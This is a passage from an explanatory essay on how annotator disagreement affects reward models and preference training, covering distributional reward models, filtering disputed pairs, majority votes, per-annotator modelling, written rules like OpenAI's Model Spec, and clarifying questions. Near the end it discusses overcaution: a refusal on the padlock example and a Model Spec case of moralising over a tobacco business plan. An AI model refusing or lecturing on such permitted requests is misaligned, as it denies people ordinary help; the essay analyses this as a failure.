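| Most declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Annotators preferred different responses | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Some significantly preferred each response | 82.0% | 69.0% |

The reward models were as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Training on all the labels made them less decisive on both kinds of pair but didn't help them distinguish the two. The results for HelpSteer2 were similar, though the models were slightly less decisive on divided pairs than on agreed ones (72.2% against 75.1% with majority votes).

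The likely explanation is that these models could not distinguish, from the text alone, the pairs that would divide people. The calculation for the 70/30 pairs assumes that the reward model can distinguish them from 95/5 pairs. If it can't, it learns an average gap for both. Pairs that differ greatly in length or style might also get large gaps because most annotators prefer one style, even though annotators disagree more about these pairs. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

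Language models that act as judges behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. In another test, which used ambiguous prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations, but only 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. The same preference would presumably put Response B in the landlord example at a disadvantage.

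### Majority labels and overconfidence

A similar problem has appeared in text classifiers. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on majority labels and another on soft labels. A third learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately and averaged the predictions.

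Muhumuza and colleagues looked especially at posts that all the crowdworkers considered harmful but that some labeled "hate speech" and others "offensive". When the majority-label classifier got one of these wrong, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 71%, compared with 65% with soft labels and 50% with separate annotators.

Neither alternative made the classifier more accurate on disputed posts. The first two methods were right about 80% of the time when annotators had agreed and 58% of the time when they hadn't. Predicting each annotator separately lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%. But accuracy here means matching the majority of three annotators, and three different people could easily have reached the opposite majority on a disputed post. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be defensible answers.

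The confidence figures are hard to interpret too. Averaging 106 different predictions tends to lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so lower confidence in errors doesn't by itself show that a classifier detects disputed posts.

The annotators also highlighted the words that supported their labels. When two people chose different harmful labels for a post, their highlights overlapped by an average of 59% by Hooper's measure, about the same as when two people chose the same label. They had evidently noticed much the same words, so misreading the posts is unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement. They could still have misunderstood where the instructions drew the line between offensive posts and hate speech.

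The study tested only BERT, an older type of language model, on one dataset. It didn't test reward models, and Muhumuza and colleagues present the extension to them as a hypothesis. The experiments by Fang and colleagues support the part about overconfidence.

### Scores with a spread

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions of this. One predicted an average and a spread, and the other predicted the probability of each of several scores. When they ranked responses by the low end of the second version's range, the harmful answer ranked higher on 13% of the trick prompts, down from 32% when they used that version's average score. Its accuracy at picking helpful responses stayed the same.

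Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model to match how many annotators chose a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. They tested whether the models could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed.

They measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement. For the models with a spread, they weighed the gap against the spread, and for the rating model, they looked for responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

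| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Share giving each rating | Not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved on the ordinary ones by about 0.16 in AUROC on each dataset, without losing much accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. But a model with an AUROC of 0.648 still ranks the two pairs wrongly about 35% of the time. Each test set also contained only about 70 strongly divided pairs, so the figures could easily be off by a few hundredths.

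Part of the improvement comes from the ordinary models doing worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues also tested Nemotron, a large reward model, on MultiPref, and it scored 0.400. Reversing the rule, so that large gaps indicate disagreement, would have given 0.600, close to the 0.615 for the model with a spread. Nobody would have known to reverse it in advance, but this suggests that an ordinary score can contain some information about disagreement.

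Contested examples are also difficult to identify in other tasks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models that detect sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on soft labels beat a simple method based on word frequencies by only 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC at identifying contested comments.

An average and a spread may also describe opinion poorly when some people rate a response 5 and others rate it 1, because few people hold the average view. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that individual ratings in HelpSteer2 often form separate clusters. Its model can predict a distribution of ratings with several peaks, and does so more often for responses that divided annotators.

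### What the spread means

The spread a reward model predicts for a response may not measure disagreement. Fang and colleagues prove that if a model predicts an average and a spread for every response, multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. For example, the model predicts that 70% of people will choose A over B if A's average is 0.74 higher and both spreads are 1, or if A's average is 2.22 higher and both spreads are 3. Comparisons alone therefore can't show how large the spread is.

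They solve this by collecting two more facts about each response, whether it reaches a low standard and whether it reaches a high one. Suppose the low standard is −1 on the scoring scale and the high one is 1. If 84% of people say a response reaches the low standard and 16% say it reaches the high one, its average score is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2, so opinion is more divided.

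In their experiments, adding these standards raised accuracy on RewardBench to 82.1% for the small model trained on MultiPref. But the quality judgments came from other reward models and language models, not from people. Some of the improvement could therefore come from copying a better judge, and the spread these models learned may be a poor measure of how much people disagree.

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model is a language model whose probabilities for the digits "1" to "9" serve as the probabilities of those ratings. To predict a choice between A and B, engineers add up the probabilities of all the rating pairs in which A's is higher. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. In a fairer comparison with Bradley–Terry training, using the same 32-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.1% to 2.1%.

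The paper also states that its method can represent disagreement among annotators, because the ratings can have more than one peak. The experiments don't establish this, since they used standard datasets with one preferred and one rejected response per pair and mostly measured whether the model picked the preferred one.

The 70/30 labels show why several peaks would be hard to interpret. One model could give A a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of a 1, and always rate B at 5. Another could always rate A at 5 and give B a 30% chance of a 9 and a 70% chance of a 1. They fit the labels equally well because both predict that 70% of people will choose A, but A is the divisive response in the first model and B is in the second.

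Another approach uses several reward models that score responses differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to match the share of models that favour a response to the share of annotators who do, and proves that a fairly small group of models can come close. If 70% of labels favoured A and 30% favoured B, seven of ten models would favour A and three would favour B. That would represent the minority well if those annotators firmly preferred B, but if their labels were slips, the three models would reproduce mistakes.

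## How should feedback collection and training treat disagreement?

The right way to treat disagreement depends on its cause, because each of the usual options works for only some causes. Developers who haven't investigated the cause are guessing which option to use.

### Dropping disputed pairs

Some developers remove pairs of responses that annotators disagree on. This makes sense if disagreement means nobody can tell which label is right, perhaps because the annotators were careless or the responses are about equally good.

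The original release of HelpSteer2's preference labels left out such pairs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. They kept the three labels closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. For example, they would drop a pair labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three run from −1 to 3. They then excluded the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, so about 30% of all pairs were not used to train the reward model.

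Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but removing disagreement always raises agreement. If three annotators labeled 1,000 pairs by flipping coins, they would be unanimous on about 250, and a dataset of only those pairs would have a kappa of 1.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same filter to a newer dataset of over 40,000 pairs. They explain that wide disagreement suggests either that the task is too subjective or that some annotators missed something important. A closer look could correct what annotators missed, but disagreement on a subjective task may be real information about what people want, and the filter discards both kinds. Their reward models did very well on a standard benchmark, which shows that filtered data can be good training material but not that the filter helped.

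*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tests the filter more directly. Its developers build chatbots that play characters, and they had three annotators judge each pair by which response was more engaging. They trained reward models on different selections of the labels and tested them on pairs with unanimous labels:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy when scoring responses separately | Accuracy when comparing responses |
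|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| Every label | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Dropping disputed pairs gave no clear advantage, even on the pairs that labelers agreed on, where it should have helped most. According to the paper, however, engagement is subjective, and factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

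When the test used one annotator's label for every pair, including disputed pairs, the trained models scored 59% to 62%, little better than the 59% scored without training. The paper attributes this to noise in the labels, but firm differences in taste would have the same effect.

Dropping disputed pairs does not keep a model neutral on disputed questions either. When 70% of labels favour A across many similar pairs, three random annotators all choose A 34.3% of the time and all choose B 2.7% of the time. Training only on those unanimous pairs produces a score gap of ln(0.343 / 0.027), or 2.54, compared with 0.85 for training on every label and 1.29 for training on majority votes. The filter therefore suppresses the minority view even more than a majority vote does.

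### Taking the majority or correcting the label

A majority vote works well if one response really is better and each annotator, judging independently, is more likely than not to recognise it. But if a common misconception leaves each annotator only 30% likely to be right, the majority of a five-person panel will be right 16% of the time, and adding annotators will lower that figure further.

More elaborate methods give some annotators more weight than others. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), traces them to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates a hidden correct label for each item and each annotator's error rates. Because these methods assume that a correct label exists, they can count unusual taste as carelessness, as can the reliability scores described earlier.

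Developers can also use reward models to correct labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept a label if it matched the outputs of two reward models and reversed it if it didn't. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With one earlier reward model instead, the figures were 69% and 57%.

The 92% is good evidence that most people would reject many of the original labels. It doesn't show that the original annotators made mistakes, because a sincere minority preference would look the same to someone checking the label. Reward models are also a poor guide to when a label should be left alone, since the ones Zhang and colleagues tested favored one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

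### Keeping every label

Keeping every label makes sense if the developer wants to know how many people prefer each response. It tends to make a reward model's probabilities more reliable, and in the *CharacterFlywheel* test the conflicting labels did little harm. But it counts careless labels as much as careful ones, and a language model trained on the resulting scores may still give the majority's response almost every time.

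*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting annotators by how consistent they are with themselves:

loss = sum over annotators of (reliability × loss on that annotator's labels)

Reliability combines several checks, including whether annotators make the same choice when asked again later, when the question is reworded, and when the responses are reordered. Averaging these checks can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose an annotator scores 90% on the first two but only 30% on order, because they usually pick the response on the left. Their average is 70%, but their lowest score, 30%, more fairly describes someone who is barely reading the responses.

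Unlike weighting by agreement with others, this method gives full weight to people with unusual but settled tastes. It also gives full weight to people who consistently misapply the instructions, so developers would still need to check for such errors.

### Modelling groups or individuals

If people have lasting differences in taste, a developer can train a model to predict what each annotator, or each group of annotators, would choose. Xu and Jurgens describe some methods that give the model a separate output for each annotator, and others that represent each annotator as a list of numbers learned from their labels.

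Most annotators have labelled too little for a model to learn their preferences from their labels alone, so many methods use partial pooling, which combines a person's labels with the general pattern. Suppose annotators choose the shorter response half the time overall, but one person chose it in three of four pairs. If the general pattern counts as 16 labels, 8 of them for the shorter response, the estimate for that person is (3 + 8) / (4 + 16), or 55%. If they had chosen the shorter response in 300 of 400 pairs, the estimate would be (300 + 8) / (400 + 16), or 74%.

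Grouping people by age, gender or nationality needs less data, but it often predicts their judgments poorly. Xu and Jurgens report that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxic language, while demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement in less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. Moral values also influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. The age differences described earlier therefore justify studying what older users want, but not assuming that a particular 70-year-old wants it.

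Even perfect predictions of what each group wants wouldn't settle whose preference the model should follow. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, suggests measuring "minority regret", how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model designed for it. In the college application example, low-income students would have a regret of 10 points each if the chatbot left out the Pell Grant. A developer who knows such numbers can at least choose openly, but would have to ask people how much the difference matters to them.

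### Settling the matter by a written rule

Developers can also tell annotators which kind of response to prefer. This should help if annotators disagree because they lack a common standard, and if the developer can set a good one. The best evidence that rules raise agreement comes from indexing, where prescriptive aids raised it about fourfold in one early test.

Rules for annotators can also affect a model's behavior. When one version of the *CharacterFlywheel* chatbot used too many emojis, the developers changed both the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer. Because they changed both, we can't tell how much the guidelines contributed.

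Some annotation rules are safer than others. Wang, Zeng and colleagues told annotators to penalise responses in the wrong language, which is hard to fault. They also told them to check whether code contained enough comments to be readable. Applying that rule strictly would probably increase agreement, but the reward model would then learn to score heavily commented code higher, even for experienced programmers who find it cluttered. As Cooper argued for indexing, agreement alone can't show that the standard serves users.

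An indexing service's policy and a developer's published specification are both meant to help people reach the same judgment. The National Library of Medicine's rule against indexing suggested future applications settles whether the rice farmers in the owl article should get a term. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets a similar goal for the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. After reading a rule, one person should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly allowed or not, apart from some judgment calls at the margins. The Spec also gives examples of good and bad responses, often to prompts near the boundary of a rule. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response writes the plan, while the bad one first dwells on whether the user can justify the business ethically.

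In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules so that style would depend more on users' preferences. Values can conflict, so annotators working from them alone would have more to disagree about. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. An indexing manual could have the same weakness. An example of how to index cost tables would be more useful than one showing that the owl article belongs under "Owls".

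The comparison between the two kinds of policy has limits. The National Library of Medicine writes its rules for the people who make the records, while OpenAI describes how a model should behave without fully explaining how to train it, so a developer still has to turn such a document into instructions for annotators. An index gives every searcher the same terms, so its producer has to choose one level of exhaustivity, but a model can adapt to each user. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules in the Spec are defaults that users and developers can change.

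A developer can test a rule by asking people who didn't write it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't. In a related study, OpenAI had participants rate possible criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. Such ratings could show why two annotators disagree about the landlord question. If one rates "asks for missing information" 8 and the other rates it −3, the developer knows which rule to write or reconsider.

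### Asking the user or offering alternatives

Some disagreements arise because annotators are guessing what a user meant. In those cases, the model can cover several readings of the request where possible and ask for clarification where needed. According to Mowshowitz, the October Model Spec favours this approach.

Whether a model should ask users what they want before responding depends on how divided users are. Suppose 70% of users want response A and the rest want B, and a response is worth 1 point to someone who wants it and nothing to anyone else. Always giving A scores an average of 0.7 points. Asking first scores 1 point minus a penalty for the interruption, so it is better if the penalty is below 0.3. If 95% of users want A, asking is better only if the penalty is below 0.05. A developer who kept only majority votes can't tell these two situations apart.

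Ordinary feedback may also discourage models from asking clarifying questions. The *CharacterFlywheel* developers found that users often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured wordy responses over questions. Annotators who see only one turn of a conversation could easily undervalue questions too, since they never see the better answer that a question leads to. To test fairly whether asking helps, a developer would have to let people finish conversations with a model that asks and one that doesn't, then compare how satisfied they were.

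### What indexing suggests about collecting labels

Developers can choose more sensibly among these options if they collect better evidence about why annotators disagree. Research on indexers suggests four ways to do this, though these are inferences because the indexing studies didn't involve preference labels.

Feedback projects can have annotators repeat some items after a few weeks, as Hurwitz and Iivonen did with indexers. The sample has to be fairly large. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had only 75 repeated comparisons, so its 68% repeat rate could be off by about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the margin would be about 3 points.

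Swapping the positions of the two responses on some repeats would also help. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favoured the response they read last. Swapping them would show which explanation is right.

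Developers should also ask annotators whether each response is acceptable before asking which is better. The European Commission's reviewers accepted many index terms that their colleagues hadn't chosen, and a forced choice doesn't record when an annotator would similarly accept both responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences, and asking both questions would keep that benefit.

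Answers about acceptability need careful interpretation, because one person's "acceptable" may be a much weaker endorsement than another's. Chua and colleagues' participants accepted between 1.33 and 2.69 of the three responses on average. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, found that experts agreed more with the group when they compared two items than when they rated items one at a time. Some experts gave the highest or lowest possible rating 10% of the time, and others did so up to 81% of the time.

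Instructions should specify who the label is for. The right length for an answer depends on who will read it, just as the usefulness of "Malaysia" as an index term depends on who will search. Even careful instructions can be unclear about this. Chua and colleagues asked participants whether a response was acceptable "to you" and whether it was acceptable "in the Malaysian context", and someone could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second.

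Finally, developers should publish individual labels, with an anonymous code for each annotator. Four scores of 3 have the same average as two 1s and two 5s, but only the second set shows disagreement. Xu, Santosh and Plank note that HelpSteer2 was first released with only average scores and that a later release added the individual ones. The codes would let researchers see whether the same people always disagree with the rest.

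### Three invented pairs

Suppose five annotators split three to two on each of these pairs:

- A user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. One response gives the correct year, 1989, in a single sentence. The other describes the crowds vividly but gives 1991, and three annotators prefer it.
- A user asks how to poach an egg. One response is two sentences long. The other fills a page with timings and common problems, and three annotators prefer it.
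- A user has lost the key to their garden shed and asks how to pick the padlock. One response explains how. The other declines and suggests a locksmith, and three annotators prefer it.

| Option | Wrong date | Long recipe | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Loses an easy correction | Loses evidence about taste | Leaves the decision to other pairs |
| Take the majority | Rewards the wrong date | Rewards the long recipe | Rewards refusing |
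| Keep every label | Slightly favours the wrong date | Slightly favours the long recipe | Slightly favours refusing |
| Model groups or individuals | Treats a mistake as a taste | Can suit the recipe to the reader | May help whoever wants help, whatever the risk |
| Apply a written rule | Works if annotators check facts | Suits some readers and not others | Treats similar requests alike |
| Ask or offer alternatives | Doesn't help | Can give the short recipe and offer more | Can't confirm who owns the shed |

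Someone should check the date and correct the label, no matter how many annotators preferred the livelier answer. Their votes may still be useful, since they suggest that people would enjoy a vivid answer with the right year.

The developer probably doesn't need to pick an overall winner between the two recipes. They can choose a default length, let users change it, and collect labels for particular readers, such as someone who has never cooked.

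The padlock example is the strongest argument for a written rule, because a burglar's victims have an interest in the answer but aren't users and may not be among the annotators. A count of preferences would therefore leave them out. But if the rule forbids explanations that are harmless and easy to find, annotators who follow it will agree perfectly and train the model to refuse people with ordinary problems.

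### Does plurality excuse careless work?

One risk of preserving disagreement is that annotators could defend any label as their honest opinion. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that attentive and casual users are indistinguishable when the two responses they are comparing are almost equally good.

Feedback projects can check whether annotators are careful by using pairs where one response is clearly better. Suppose a careful annotator chooses the better response 90% of the time on such pairs, and a careless one chooses at random. Over 20 pairs, the careful annotator will get about 18 right and the careless one about 10. If the responses were so similar that careful annotators chose the better one only 52% of the time, the expected scores would be 10.4 and 10, too close to tell the two apart. When annotators who do well on the clear pairs disagree about which of two recipes is better,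 their disagreement shouldn't be treated as carelessness.

Discussion can also expose mistakes. For *EditScore* (2025), two experts discussed each set of edited images, and complete agreement on one aspect of quality rose by 12%. An annotator who missed something will usually change their label when a colleague points it out, as the hurried indexer would withdraw "Rice". But people also defer to confident colleagues, so annotators should record their own labels and reasons before they talk.

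### Must a model give one answer?

Developers don't have to choose one correct label just because a model has to answer somehow, since one answer can contain more than one view. Chua and colleagues note that if someone asks when Malaysia became independent, 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya, while 1963 is when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A single sentence can give both dates and explain the difference.

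Sometimes the model does have to choose, as with the padlock. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare such cases to a court, which issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting judges' opinions. A developer can likewise train the model on one policy and keep the dissenting labels and the reasons for them. If honest users later complain about refusals, the developer can start by rereading what the two dissenting annotators wrote.
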